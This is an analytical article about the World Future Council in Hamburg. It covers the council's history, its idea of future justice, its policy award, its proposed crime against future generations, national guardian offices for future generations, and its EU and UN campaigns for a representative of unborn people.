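# The World Future Council and its campaign for future generations

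## The World Future Council and its idea of future justice

The World Future Council is a charitable foundation in Hamburg that lobbies governments, parliaments and the United Nations on behalf of people not yet born. The name also refers to the foundation's councillors, a body of up to 50 members who set its agenda. The council holds no public office and has no legal powers. Its staff look for laws they think other countries should copy, give prizes to the best of them, and press for public offices to represent future generations inside government. The council bases this work on a programme it calls future justice, which involves judging and rewriting laws so that they are fair to present and future generations and to the natural world.

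The UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations defines future generations as people who do not yet exist, which leaves out children alive today. The council's own usage varies. Its 2017 annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017*, describes future justice as respecting the rights of our children and their children. In the same report, Sándor Fülöp, a councillor and Hungary's former parliamentary commissioner for future generations, suggests that future generations are first of all ourselves, or rather our foresighted, moral selves. In *What are Future Generations?*, the council invokes a rule of thinking seven generations ahead, which it puts at about 150 years. The difference matters in practice because a ten-year-old can protest now and vote within a decade, which someone born in 2150 cannot do.

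The closest legal term to future justice is intergenerational equity, the principle that each generation holds the Earth in trust and should pass it on in no worse condition. Future justice is broader because it also covers fairness among people alive today. The council also distinguishes it from sustainability, which the German development ministry defines as meeting present needs without restricting the opportunities of future generations. The aim of future justice is to put the rights of those generations into law, although philosophers dispute whether people who do not yet exist can have rights.

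### From a radio talk to a Hamburg foundation

Jakob von Uexküll, a former member of the European Parliament who founded the Right Livelihood Award (the "alternative Nobel Prize") in 1980, first proposed the World Future Council on German radio in 1998. He developed the idea with Herbert Girardet, who wrote and made films about the ecology of cities. Girardet had tried something similar in London in the 1980s with a group called the Council for Posterity. He recalls on the World Future Council's podcast, *The Good Council*, that the group had no funding and hardly any publicity.

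The two men launched an initiative for the new body in London in October 2004, together with a book. The revised edition, *Shaping Our Future* (von Uexküll and Girardet, 2005), set out plans for 100 eminent members and up to 24 expert commissions. Von Uexküll thought the council might one day become an elected "Earth Senate". The two men also resolved not to open the council until they had money for the first phase.

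The World Future Council (2007) announced that the city of Hamburg and the mail-order entrepreneur Michael Otto had agreed to provide €5 million over three years. Half would come from public funds, 30 per cent from Otto personally, and the last million from donors whom Otto and the mayor promised to find. The founders had been negotiating with several cities, offering the headquarters to the first that made such a commitment. The council opened in Hamburg on 10 May 2007, with places for 50 members instead of 100. The World Future Council's *Founder & Co-Founders* gives 2007 as the founding year and lists von Uexküll as founder and Girardet, Otto and the entrepreneur Barbara Seiller as co-founders. Reference works that give 2004 or 2005, or that name Seiller as founder, probably refer to the London start or to the legal foundation, which Hamburg recognised as charitable in 2005.

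On the day of the launch, von Uexküll explained the council's purpose with a slogan from the American War of Independence, "No taxation without representation". People today, he said in DW's *We Are Taxing the Lives of Future Generations* (2007), are taxing the lives of future generations without giving them a say. The council cannot give future generations this representation, because the unborn cannot elect or dismiss a councillor. The members acknowledged this limit in their founding statement, the Hamburg Call to Action, which Earth Charter International's *ECI Congratulates the World Future Council* (2007) reproduces in full. They said that they represented nobody but themselves and had no mandate beyond their own "conscience and integrity". The council's authority therefore depends on the standing of its members and the quality of its proposals. Girardet says governments usually reply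 that there are no votes in future generations.

The council's members are distinguished, and the membership leans heavily towards environmental and peace campaigning. The World Future Council's *Jahresbericht 2024 und ein Blick nach vorne* (2025) lists, among others, the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, the former UN General Assembly president María Fernanda Espinosa and Anders Wijkman, honorary president of the Club of Rome. A supervisory board appoints the management, and a youth forum of 11 people works alongside the council.

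The World Future Council is very small for a body with worldwide aims. According to its audited accounts, the *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2025*, it took in about €1.19 million in 2025, employed eight people on average, and covered a deficit of €48,500 from reserves. Its launch funding alone had been about €1.7 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. In 2025, private individuals gave €134,000, and companies, foundations and public bodies gave about €1.03 million. The larger donors in 2024 included Otto, his foundation and his company, as well as the German foreign office and development ministry, so the council is partly funded by government grants even though it lobbies governments.

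Neshan Gunasekera, an international lawyer from Sri Lanka and a long-standing councillor, became chief executive on 1 April 2025. He succeeded Alexandra Wandel, who had organised the founding congress and then managed the council for 17 years. His appointment came with a change of strategy. After years of work on issues ranging from renewable energy to children's rights, the council has decided to concentrate on the wellbeing of future generations and nature, a return to its founding idea.

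### The 2009 paper

The fullest early statement of that idea is *Future Justice Starts Today*, a booklet by Maja Göpel, a German political economist who then directed the council's future justice work and later became a councillor. Göpel (2009) asks readers to imagine designing a whole society and writing all its rules without knowing where in that society they would live. She then asks whether they would want to change anything before pressing a "submit" button that would make it real.

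Göpel takes this from the American philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Since anyone might end up at the bottom, everyone has a selfish reason to make life there bearable. The argument applies directly to inequality today. To cover the unborn, it must also assume that people do not know which century they will live in, a step Göpel does not take.

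Rawls tried to apply the veil of ignorance across generations. His choosers do not know which generation they belong to, but they do know that they all belong to the same one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing the choosers agree on can change that, so self-interest gives them no reason to save for later generations. Rawls first addressed this problem by assuming that the choosers care about their descendants, and later by asking them to pick the rule of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Both solutions can be defended, but they have to assume some concern for other generations because the veil alone does not produce it.

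Göpel then turns from the thought experiment to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. Her objections are sound and mostly familiar. GDP leaves out the depletion of natural resources, environmental damage and anything that has no price. It can rise when more people fall ill, because treatment costs money, and it doesn't measure how income is distributed. As an alternative, she suggests Bhutan's index of Gross National Happiness, which gives equal weight to nine areas of life, including health, education, time use, living standards and psychological wellbeing. She also criticizes the practice of valuing future benefits less than present ones.

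Göpel also calls the supposed causal link between growth and wellbeing scientifically indefensible, but her evidence does not support this claim. Her examples show that GDP is an incomplete measure of welfare, not that rising incomes fail to make people better off, least of all the billion people living on less than a dollar a day mentioned at the start of the booklet.

Göpel argues that people should not do some things, given current scientific knowledge, whatever the balance of costs and benefits. She calls these "social taboos". The three broad ones are knowingly exceeding the Earth's carrying capacity, oppressing people or exploiting their fear, and keeping rules that prolong injustice and insecurity. Her concrete examples are speculative prices that keep food and water from those in need, industrial monoculture, violent ways of settling conflicts, and technologies that leave later generations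 with extreme burdens or irreversible damage. She gives nuclear power as an example of such a technology.

That example shows how hard a taboo is to use. The case for one is strongest where the facts are settled and the alternatives are clearly better. Nuclear waste burdens people who had no say in producing it, but so does carbon dioxide, and nuclear stations emit very little of it. Even someone who cares only about people in 2200 has to compare the two burdens, and a taboo forbids the comparison. The omission is odder because the council had chosen climate change as its first subject two years earlier.

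Göpel writes that in a democracy, laws cannot move far ahead of the moral consensus without losing legitimacy. So she wants change on three levels that reinforce one another: how people think and act, what laws and policies require, and how courts and authorities enforce them. New indicators and taboos work mainly on the first level. The council's principles of law-making and its award address the second, and its proposed new crime addresses the third.

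### Seven principles, tried on a prize-winner

The principles come from a declaration that the International Law Association, a private body of jurists, adopted in New Delhi in 2002. It set out seven principles of international law on sustainable development. Göpel describes these as the foundation of the council's list, which keeps all seven subjects but moves one, differentiated responsibilities, from third place to last. The jurists were describing how states should behave, and the council turned each duty into a question that anyone can ask about a particular law or policy. Göpel also restates the principles as a list of opposite faults for which legislators should scrap or amend a law.

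In 2017 the council gave its gold award to Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia whose people had brought ruined land back into use.

1. **Sustainable use of natural resources.** A law fails if it encourages people to use resources up. Tigray passes easily, since restoring exhausted soil was the whole point of the policy.

2. **Equity and the eradication of poverty.** The fault here is a law that deepens inequality or poverty, within a society or between societies. The council credits Tigray with better supplies of food and water and with support for the young. Whether the poorest households gained most is a further matter, and it would take household data to find out.

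3. **Precaution.** Where health, resources or ecosystems are at risk, governments should not wait for full proof before acting. Tigray fits awkwardly, because the damage had already happened and nobody doubted it. The programme repaired a known harm; at most, healthier soil is insurance against the next drought.

4. **Public participation, with access to information and justice.** Local people took part in the work, and the council counts this strongly in Tigray's favour. But the principle also asks whether they could see official documents and challenge decisions in court, and a shared effort on the hillsides does not answer that.

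5. **Good governance.** The evidence is indirect. Land does not recover under a programme that exists only on paper, so somebody must have administered it competently. That leaves open who controlled the money and who answered for mistakes.

6. **Integration.** Laws should treat human rights and social, economic and environmental aims together instead of trading one off against another unnoticed. This is Tigray's best mark after the first, as a single policy dealt with soil, water, food and the prospects of young people.

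7. **Common but differentiated obligations.** All states share the duty to protect the environment, and those with greater means or a greater part in the damage owe more. The idea belongs to treaties between rich and poor countries. A regional programme in a poor country can hardly breach it, unless the question becomes whether the burdens inside the region fell on those able to carry them.

The seven principles work well as a set of prompts. An assessor using them would notice a policy that restored land by driving the herders off it. They work less well as a way to measure policies, because they have no weights and no rule for conflicts. If a wind farm cuts emissions but harms a rare bird, or long public hearings delay urgent protection, two honest assessors could apply all seven principles and reach opposite verdicts. With support from Germany's Federal Environment Agency, the council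 now plans an online tool for judging the long-term effects of draft laws, and its designers will have to deal with the same difficulty.

### How the award works

The prize grew out of Girardet's proposal that the council collect the policies that produce good practice. He had compiled "best practices" in cities for the UN and found that they were not enough to bring about deeper change. The first award, in 2009, was for food security, and the winners included the food programme of the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte. In 2024, the council renamed the prize from the Future Policy Award to the World Future Policy Award.

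Each round of the award has one theme, usually with a UN agency or another international body as partner. For the 2024 award, on peace and future generations, the World Future Council asked 30,000 specialists for nominations and received 47 from 29 countries. A research team led by the councillor Alyn Ware, a peace campaigner, interviewed 55 experts, and a jury of nine chose the winners. These included the Welsh Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, Canada's feminist aid policy, and a covenant of non-violence that the Moriori people of New Zealand have kept since the fifteenth century. The procedure is careful, but the council runs it as a campaigner and was promoting laws like the Welsh act long before it gave that act a prize.

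The 2025 award had the theme "Living in Harmony with Nature and Future Generations". It honoured policies that protect, conserve and restore nature, and the council looked in particular at laws that give nature rights. Its researchers assessed 105 policies and court rulings. The ceremony took place in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, that year's partner.

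It is hard to establish whether the prize achieves its purpose of spreading good laws. The council's figures for 2024 measure publicity: more than 40 press and radio items with a potential audience of about 13 million, over 100,000 views on social media, and about 600 views of the streamed ceremony. For earlier years, it reports that four countries worked with it to adopt parts of model child-protection laws after a 2017 conference on children's rights, and that Peru's education ministry introduced an environmental education week after a council conference in Maryland.

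Those claims may well be true, but a government that sends delegates to a conference on child protection is probably already considering reform, so its later reform is weak evidence that the conference caused it. Germany's renewable energy law, the council's favourite early example, is also weak evidence of the council's influence. The law had already spread to over 40 countries and regions when von Uexküll spoke to DW on the day of the launch, so the new council could have contributed very little to that spread. A proper test would compare what happened to winning laws with what happened to similar laws that were nominated and lost, or check whether later statutes elsewhere used the winners' wording. The council's 2024 annual report contains no such comparison.

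### Crimes against future generations

The council wanted criminal trials for the worst conduct. Under Göpel's definition, a person commits a crime against future generations by doing "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to nature, to the conditions that a species or ecosystem needs to survive, or to a particular population's health, safety or means of survival. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, uses the same three adjectives for environmental damage caused by military attack. The council's proposal would extend that standard to peacetime, and so to business and government.

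Göpel explains that a crime against future generations, despite its name, would be an act committed in the present that already affects people or nature. The offence would not punish anyone for a crime yet to happen, and a court would judge the act's long-term consequences using present knowledge. She compares it to crimes against humanity, which have particular victims but are grave enough to concern everyone. Similarly, a crime against future generations would have present victims, and its long-term consequences would place it among the gravest crimes.

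In 2009 the council was studying four hypothetical cases: bottom trawling, in which boats drag heavy nets across the sea floor; gas flaring, which burns off unwanted gas at oil wells; pipeline spills that nobody cleans up; and the private trade in small arms. Göpel also cites nuclear weapons as an example of the gap she wanted to close. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that nobody can contain their destructive power in space or time, but it did not declare them unlawful in every circumstance. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who later became the court's vice-president and a councillor of the World Future Council, dissented and held that any use would be illegal.

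Several principles of criminal law make such a crime difficult to prosecute. People must be able to know in advance what is forbidden, and "severe" and "long-term" are vague terms on which to base a prison sentence. Much of the conduct is also lawful, since states license trawlers and oil wells. Göpel addressed this point with a second formulation, in which the crime covers activities that authorities approve while knowing of severe and probably irreparable consequences. Officials and ministers could then be prosecuted for decisions that their own law allowed. Causation is an even harder problem, because a court convicts individuals for what they themselves did. An oil spill has an identifiable source, but the warming from one gas flare can't be separated from the effect of all the world's other emissions.

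The mental element is a further problem. The later draft definition that the World Future Council quotes requires only knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe consequences for the long-term health, safety or survival of an identifiable group. The Rome Statute normally requires awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Long-term harm is seldom certain, so that stricter test might never lead to a conviction. But the council's examples range from nuclear weapons and deforestation to climate change and the banning of girls from school, and combined with the lower threshold, they make the offence so broad that it could cover almost any energy minister.

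The proposal never became law under its own name. The council now places its hopes in the campaign to add ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, to the Rome Statute. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed that amendment in September 2024. The campaign's best-known definition of ecocide, which a panel of lawyers drafted in 2021, uses the same test of substantial likelihood. It protects only the environment, so it does not cover the arms trade or the exclusion of girls from school. It also requires that the act be unlawful or wanton, which partly answers the objection about licensed industries. In its own legal work, the council has turned to courts that do not try individuals. It argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that states must protect the oceans from climate damage, and submitted an opinion on climate protection to the International Court of Justice.

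## How a guardian for future generations works

The council wants an official, whom it calls a guardian for future generations, to speak for unborn people while ministers are still deciding. Prizes and trials, by contrast, deal with laws and acts that already exist. The council has asked for guardians in national governments, in the European Union and at the United Nations, where the title would be High Commissioner.

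Göpel wrote the council's brochure on the model, *Guarding our Future* (2013), with a colleague, Catherine Pearce. It traces the need for a guardian to the way governments work. Elections every three to five years reward spending that pays off before the next vote. Ministries pursue separate targets, so one may subsidise an activity whose damage another pays to clean up. The people who will live with the results have no vote. The UN's Brundtland commission wrote of this in 1987, "We act as we do because we can get away with it."

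The council later commissioned *Establishing an EU 'Guardian for Future Generations'* (Nesbit and Illés, 2015) from the Institute for European Environmental Policy. The study identifies another, more technical cause. When officials weigh costs against benefits, they apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 3 per cent, a benefit of €100 in fifty years counts for about €23 today.

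Short election cycles and divided ministries also harm people alive today, and a good cabinet committee could repair some of that damage. Future generations need a representative only because they cannot vote.

Göpel and Pearce give the guardian four roles. As an ombudsperson, an official who takes up citizens' complaints, the guardian carries public concerns to the committees and departments that write the laws. It also links departments, giving them reasons to cooperate and spotting policies that work against each other. As an adviser, it helps find solutions. As an auditor, it looks for conflicts of interest and for whatever keeps agreed policies from taking effect. These roles are in tension because an adviser needs the trust of ministers whom an auditor may have to embarrass. Fülöp, the former Hungarian commissioner, told Nesbit and Illés that his office had to balance cooperation with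 confrontation.

### One complaint, from petition to court

Fülöp's office had the fullest powers of any guardian so far. Suppose that in 2010 a resident of a Hungarian town learned that its council planned to rezone a wood for housing. She could petition the commissioner, who could also open a case without a complaint. His staff could then demand every relevant document. They could investigate the town, because his mandate expressly included local planning, and the developer, because his jurisdiction covered private companies.

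If the complaint held up, the commissioner would normally send the town a recommendation, which it was free to reject. If it did, he could take the matter to Parliament. In exceptional cases he could order the activity halted or changed, or bring a case before an administrative or civil court. Most of the office's influence therefore depended on persuasion, which the possibility of a court case strengthened.

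According to Nesbit and Illés, the office helped stop the privatisation of state forests and public water utilities and protected thousands of hectares of green land from building. They take this list from the office's annual report for 2011, so it shows what the office believed it had achieved.

### Five tests and three offices

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001, and Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, ran it until 2006. He covered twelve areas of policy, from education to natural resources. He could examine any bill and appear before the committee handling it. His objections could hold a bill up, an informal power that Göpel and Pearce compare to the filibuster in the US Congress.

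A 1986 act created the post of Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment in New Zealand. The commissioner is an independent officer of Parliament who serves five-year terms, investigates anything that may harm the environment, and makes non-binding recommendations. The office had sixteen staff in 2013.

Göpel and Pearce judge these two offices and Hungary's by five tests.

| Test | Israel | Hungary | New Zealand |
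|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from other government posts | Weaker than Hungary | Strongest, though Parliament controlled the budget | Weaker than Hungary |
| Transparency, with a clear mandate and regular reports | Regular reports, but politicians or the media tended to influence its opinions | Regular reports and the most direct mandate to publish independently | Regular reports, with the same outside influences as in Israel |
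| Legitimacy and public support | Wide press coverage | Grew out of a citizens' campaign | Good relations with all sides during investigations |
| Access to information | Narrower than in Hungary | All relevant documents | Narrower than in Hungary |
| Accessibility to the public | No right of petition | Petitions | Petitions |

Hungary comes first or joint first on every test, but this ranking was already out of date when the brochure appeared in February 2013. A new constitution had taken effect in January 2012, and the commissioner had become a deputy who needed a superior's approval to use his powers. Fülöp resigned in September 2012. Göpel and Pearce report all this, yet their checklist still describes the old office. They also mark Israel and New Zealand down on legitimacy because "government decree" created their offices, although elsewhere in the brochure they say that the Knesset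 created Israel's and an act of Parliament created New Zealand's.

New Zealand's commissioner does worse on most of the tests but outlasted the other two. The tests describe a good office while it exists, but they leave out how long it is likely to last and how much power it has. The political scientist Graham Smith cites a version of the council's list that adds authority as a sixth characteristic. In *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), he also proposes adding inclusiveness, meaning that citizens should help set the guardian's agenda.

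### The Welsh commissioner

In 2011 the British government closed the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, an advisory body. It wanted to save money and, Nesbit and Illés report, thought that unelected bodies should not advise on policy. The Welsh government kept on the Welsh member, Peter Davies, as an interim commissioner and then created a more secure successor office. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act of 2015 makes public bodies set objectives for sustainable development and report on them, and the auditor general checks how they do it.

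The act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and monitors the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner cannot halt a project, but public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations and give reasons if they decide not to follow them.

Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a planned new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport. Wales's first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in June 2019, and supporters of the act often cite this as its great success. Drakeford gave the cost and the damage to wetlands as his reasons, and environmental groups had fought the road for years, so it is hard to separate Howe's influence on the decision from theirs. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023 for a term that runs to 2030. The office reached its tenth year in 2026, which is twice as long as Israel's lasted.

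### Counting guardians and measuring their powers

Michael Rose, a political scientist at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, searched for offices that represent future generations in the 84 countries and territories that the research organisation Freedom House rated as free (*Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, 2024). He counted only bodies that had staff, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit across policy areas, and that gave future people at least as much weight as the living. He found 25, mostly in Europe, of which 16 still existed. New Zealand's commissioner is not among the 25, probably because its remit is environmental.

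Rose sorts the 25 bodies by who may sit on them. Nine are independent guardians, whose members usually hold no political office and are chosen for their expertise. Six are internal bodies of politicians or officials, such as the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. The other ten are councils where unions, employers, environmental groups and other interests have seats. Eight of the ten councils still exist, but only four of the nine guardians do.

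Rose compares their formal power by giving each body up to 21 points. A body gets one point for each instrument it holds from a list of nine, such as the right to propose laws, delay them or sue, and one more if any instrument can force a reply. It can earn up to five points for the stages of policymaking it reaches, three for the branches of government, and three for its legal basis, with a place in the constitution scoring highest. All points count equally, so a right to sue adds no more than a right to run publicity campaigns, and Rose calls the total a rough measure.

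A second paper, *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose 2024), which the journal *Policy Studies* published online in January 2025, compares eight of the nine independent guardians, leaving out Wales's interim commissioner. Hungary's original office scores 19, Israel's 15, Hungary's deputy commissioner 13 and the Welsh commissioner 12. A French council of the 1990s scores 6.

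These scores describe formal powers. Neither study measures whether governments changed their decisions, which Rose says would require much deeper case studies. A commissioner with few powers may still persuade a sympathetic minister, and having many powers does not guarantee influence.

The second paper settles one dispute by showing that strong guardians can be created in unpromising conditions, though nobody has counted the attempts that failed. Some philosophers had argued that a short-sighted democracy would never create a strong guardian, because doing so would take the foresight it lacks. Rose looked at conditions that ought to make foresight easier, including growth, low unemployment and a government of few parties. Wales had most of them, but Israel and Hungary set up the two most powerful offices despite high unemployment and weak growth.

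### Who elected the guardian?

A guardian is unelected, but so are judges and auditors in most countries, and few people object to that. The harder problem is that unborn people cannot dismiss a guardian, just as they cannot dismiss a councillor, and they cannot object if the guardian mistakes personal politics for their needs.

One answer is that the guardian only advises. Nesbit and Illés write that a European guardian could not replace or obstruct democratic decisions, but would have a duty to point out when those decisions neglected future people. This answer fits Wales, where elected politicians make the final decisions, but it does not cover Fülöp's power to halt an activity or Shoham's power to delay a bill.

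Smith defends stronger powers differently. He argues that democracies have always needed independent bodies to watch over elected politicians, as classical Athens did with its auditors and overseers. Parliaments create these offices by law, which gives them a democratic basis. This is a fair reply, but if the guardian is legitimate because parliament created the office, then parliament may also legitimately abolish it.

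Smith's other proposed remedy is to have citizens chosen by lot help judge petitions and work through future scenarios, partly because long-term questions involve values as well as science. He adds that future generations will disagree among themselves, since climate policy will affect people born in 2040 and 2140 differently. A varied panel is more likely than a lone commissioner to notice such conflicts. But the panel makes the guardian answerable to living citizens, and Smith accepts that they cannot adequately reflect what future people will think.

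The objection is much weaker where needs are certain. We don't need to ask people in 2150 to know that they will want clean water and breathable air. Rose reports that Shoham aimed to keep the widest range of choices open for future people rather than determine what they would want, and that this led him to subjects such as drinking water, air quality and food.

The case for a guardian is strongest when the harm is hard to reverse and affects something everyone depends on. Most guardians cover more than such harms. Howe's 2020 report sets out "What Future Generations Need" in housing, mental health and even public procurement, where parties disagree about what living people need. Göpel and Pearce prefer a wider remit, and praise Israel's coverage of twelve policy areas as closer to complete protection than the environmental mandates of Hungary and New Zealand.

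### Why strong offices lose their powers

By the time of Rose's second paper, governments had dismantled four guardians. These had lasted five and a half years on average, and each ended close to a change of government. In Israel, members of the Knesset quarrelled with Shoham over his budget and his influence on their work, and when his term ended they left the post empty. Smith thinks the office's standing depended too heavily on Shoham personally.

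Hungary's office had much deeper roots. An environmental group, Protect the Future!, campaigned for it from 2000, and László Sólyom, a former president of the constitutional court, drafted the bill. The bill failed twice before winning support from all the main parties in 2007, and Parliament elected Fülöp by a two-thirds majority in 2008. That support did not save the office after the right-wing party Fidesz won the 2010 election with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. The new constitution promises to preserve forests, water and biodiversity for future generations, but the accompanying reform took away the commissioner's independence.

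Fülöp's powers had let him interfere with water companies, forests and building land, where owners and ministries had money at stake. Future generations, who stood to gain most from his work, could not vote for a party that promised to keep him. Any guardian who uses strong powers will make similar enemies, and only living voters who care about the office can defend it.

Guardians with little power can also be short-lived. The French council had little more than the right to speak, and it collapsed in 1995 when its president resigned over nuclear weapons tests. Rose concludes that guardians last longest when they have moderate powers, are established by an act of parliament, and to some extent both depend on the politicians they advise and are needed by them.

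That advice is sensible but rests on very few cases. Rose classes three of the eight guardians as strong, because they had a basis in statute and at least one power that nobody could ignore. Two of those three no longer exist, and neither do two of the five weaker ones. If Israel had appointed a successor to Shoham, the strong offices would have the better record. Malta's guardian survives, though it scores no higher than the UK commission that closed in 2011.

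The individual histories are better evidence than the averages, and they pose a problem for the council. The council puts independence first on its checklist, but Rose finds that governments dismantled the two most independent guardians.

### The European guardian that never came

By 2013 the council had drafted a law for a guardian at the EU, and two years later it asked Nesbit and Illés how to get one established. They propose an office that would comment on the European Commission's draft laws, then advise the governments and the Parliament that vote on them. It would also choose subjects for its own inquiries and report every two years on how well the EU protects future people.

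Writing the office into the EU treaties would protect it best, but governments were reluctant to reopen them. Nesbit and Illés also considered giving the task to an existing body such as the European Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman deals with bad administration, while a guardian would have to question the policies themselves. A separate law would need support that did not yet exist. Nesbit and Illés therefore recommended starting with an agreement on better lawmaking that the three main EU institutions were negotiating, and seeking a law or a treaty change later. The agreement the institutions signed in 2016 did not include a guardian.

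In 2024 the European Commission gave one of its members, Glenn Micallef, responsibility for intergenerational fairness. A panel of citizens met over three weekends in the autumn of 2025 and gave him 24 recommendations, according to the Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*. One called for an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness, with a chamber of experts and a chamber of citizens chosen by lot. Smith had proposed something similar ten years earlier.

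The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, adopted on 5 March 2026, does not provide for such a council. The Commission promises to keep checking major proposals for their effects on young people, to compile an Intergenerational Fairness Index, and to publish a progress report in early 2028. It cites Malta's guardian as an inspiring example.

In *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations welcomes the strategy as a milestone but regrets that it leaves out the council, which the foundation had supported. It points out that the strategy is not binding and warns that the index cannot be used to measure EU policy, because national governments control pensions, education and most social spending. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, makes a similar complaint in *Europe’s first intergenerational fairness strategy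 falls short on action* (2026).

The index appeared in October 2026 with a pledge that anyone may sign, The Brussels Times reported in *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026). That month the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, called for fairness between generations to become a measurable principle in all EU policies, according to its *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026). Nesbit and Illés had used this committee to show that a place in the treaties does not bring influence.

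An index can show that a policy shifts burdens onto later generations, but someone still has to object while the law is in draft. The Commission's Youth Check takes place early enough for that, but it examines effects on young people, many of whom already vote, rather than on people not yet born.

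## The campaign for a representative at the United Nations

At the United Nations, the council had to persuade 193 governments instead of one. *The High Commissioner for Future Generations* (Orellana, Pearce and Genin, 2012) contains the council's fullest design for a UN guardian. The council published the paper with the Center for International Environmental Law, a legal campaign group in Washington, on 4 June 2012, shortly before world leaders met in Rio de Janeiro for a UN conference on sustainable development. The conference was known as Rio+20 because it came twenty years after the Earth Summit in the same city.

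The High Commissioner's main task would be to argue for future generations inside the UN before decisions were made. The commissioner would take part in treaty negotiations, have wide access to information, report publicly on UN activities that harmed later generations, and submit arguments in international court cases. UN bodies would have to consider the commissioner's opinions, but the commissioner would have no veto. On request, the office would advise governments and help them set up national guardians. In time it might also hear complaints about violations of the right to a healthy environment.

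Orellana and colleagues added stronger options. The commissioner might ask states to stop acting against intergenerational equity, take legal action if they continued, and request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. Under the UN Charter, only the General Assembly, the Security Council and bodies authorised by the Assembly can request an opinion from that court, and the Secretary-General is not among them. Only states can bring cases against other states there, so it is unclear which court would have heard the commissioner's legal action. The paper nevertheless says that the office would not infringe states' sovereignty.

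The commissioner could work under the General Assembly, in the Secretary-General's office, or under the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's development work. *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations*, a February 2012 outline from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, put the cost at $10 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2010–2011. That budget covered two years, so the true share was nearer 0.4 per cent.

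### From paragraph 57 to paragraph 86

The text governments negotiated for Rio never offered anything this strong. Mason and Scheeberger (2012) recount in *After Rio+20* that in paragraph 57 of the zero draft, the first negotiating text, governments would only "agree to further consider" creating an ombudsperson or High Commissioner. In their February outline, Pearce and her co-authors called this too weak and wanted a commitment to a defined process that would end with an office.

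Some countries at first asked to delete even the weak version of the paragraph, according to *Why do we need an Ombudsperson for Future Generations*, an article the council wrote for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The council and its allies, including the group that represents children and youth in UN environmental talks, spent weeks answering delegates' questions. More than 100 people came to a workshop on 25 March about this and other proposals for reforming UN institutions.

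By 2 June, the post was still in the draft, but under a vaguer title. Paragraph 80 of the United Nations' draft *The Future We Want* (2012) proposed further consideration of a "High-level Representative for Sustainable Development and Future Generations", possibly inside an existing office. The European Union, Mexico and Switzerland supported this wording, though Switzerland wanted clarification. The United States reserved its position, and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked to delete the paragraph. The council's design for the post, which included a complaints procedure and possible lawsuits, came out on 4 June.

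The draft gives no reasons for these positions, but other passages suggest what the objections were. The Group of 77 wanted a guarantee that the UN Environment Programme would not become an inspection body for developing countries. The United States, Canada and Japan wanted a planned new forum on sustainable development to cost nothing extra. An official who needed a staff and publicised governments' failures would have worried both groups.

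Brazil, the host, then produced a compromise text that left out the post, as Alice Vincent (2012), a policy officer at the council, reported with dismay. In paragraph 86 of the final agreement, governments promised to consider "the need for promoting intergenerational solidarity" and invited the Secretary-General to report on it.

In *Rio outcome postpones action for another decade* (2012), a World Future Council press release from the last day of the conference, Göpel said that the High Commissioner "was erased from the final text". The council now gives a different account. Its *Appointment of an Envoy on Future Generations at the United Nations* describes a pioneering campaign that began in 2007 and led to "codification in the outcome document" at Rio. Göpel's account is the accurate one. Codification normally means writing something into law, but the agreement was not a treaty, and paragraph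 86 mentions no commissioner, representative or other post. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, also counts the High Commissioner among the hopes disappointed at Rio.

### The envoy that the council did not want

In August 2013 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, set out four options in the report that governments had asked for, the United Nations' *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013). Governments could still create a High Commissioner. The Secretary-General could appoint a Special Envoy for a fixed term, which would leave "less of an institutional footprint". Future generations could become a regular item on the agenda of the new UN forum on sustainable development, or existing UN agencies could simply coordinate their work. The High Commissioner Ban described would do research, advocate for future generations and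 give advice on request, but would have none of the investigative or legal powers the council had proposed.

Chris Bradford, a policy officer at the council, replied on its behalf in *A Voice for Future Generations at the United Nations*. He supported the option of a High Commissioner and rejected the other three. He wrote that an agenda item would probably come last in a crowded schedule, and that coordination would leave the work to already overstretched departments.

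Bradford objected to a Special Envoy mainly because the Secretary-General would appoint one without a decision by the General Assembly. He argued that an official with a mandate from member states would have more legitimacy and more support across the UN. He also disliked the fixed term and wanted annual reports to the Assembly, though Ban's envoy would have reported annually as well. To make the High Commissioner look affordable, he proposed a staff of three to five and a budget of $2–3 million a year, less than a third of the February 2012 figure.

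The UN created neither post. In 2021, Ban's successor, António Guterres, revived the idea in *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for renewing the UN. He proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a declaration on their interests, and a summit at which governments could agree on reforms. He also suggested giving responsibility for future generations to the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that had been idle since the last territory it supervised became independent in 1994.

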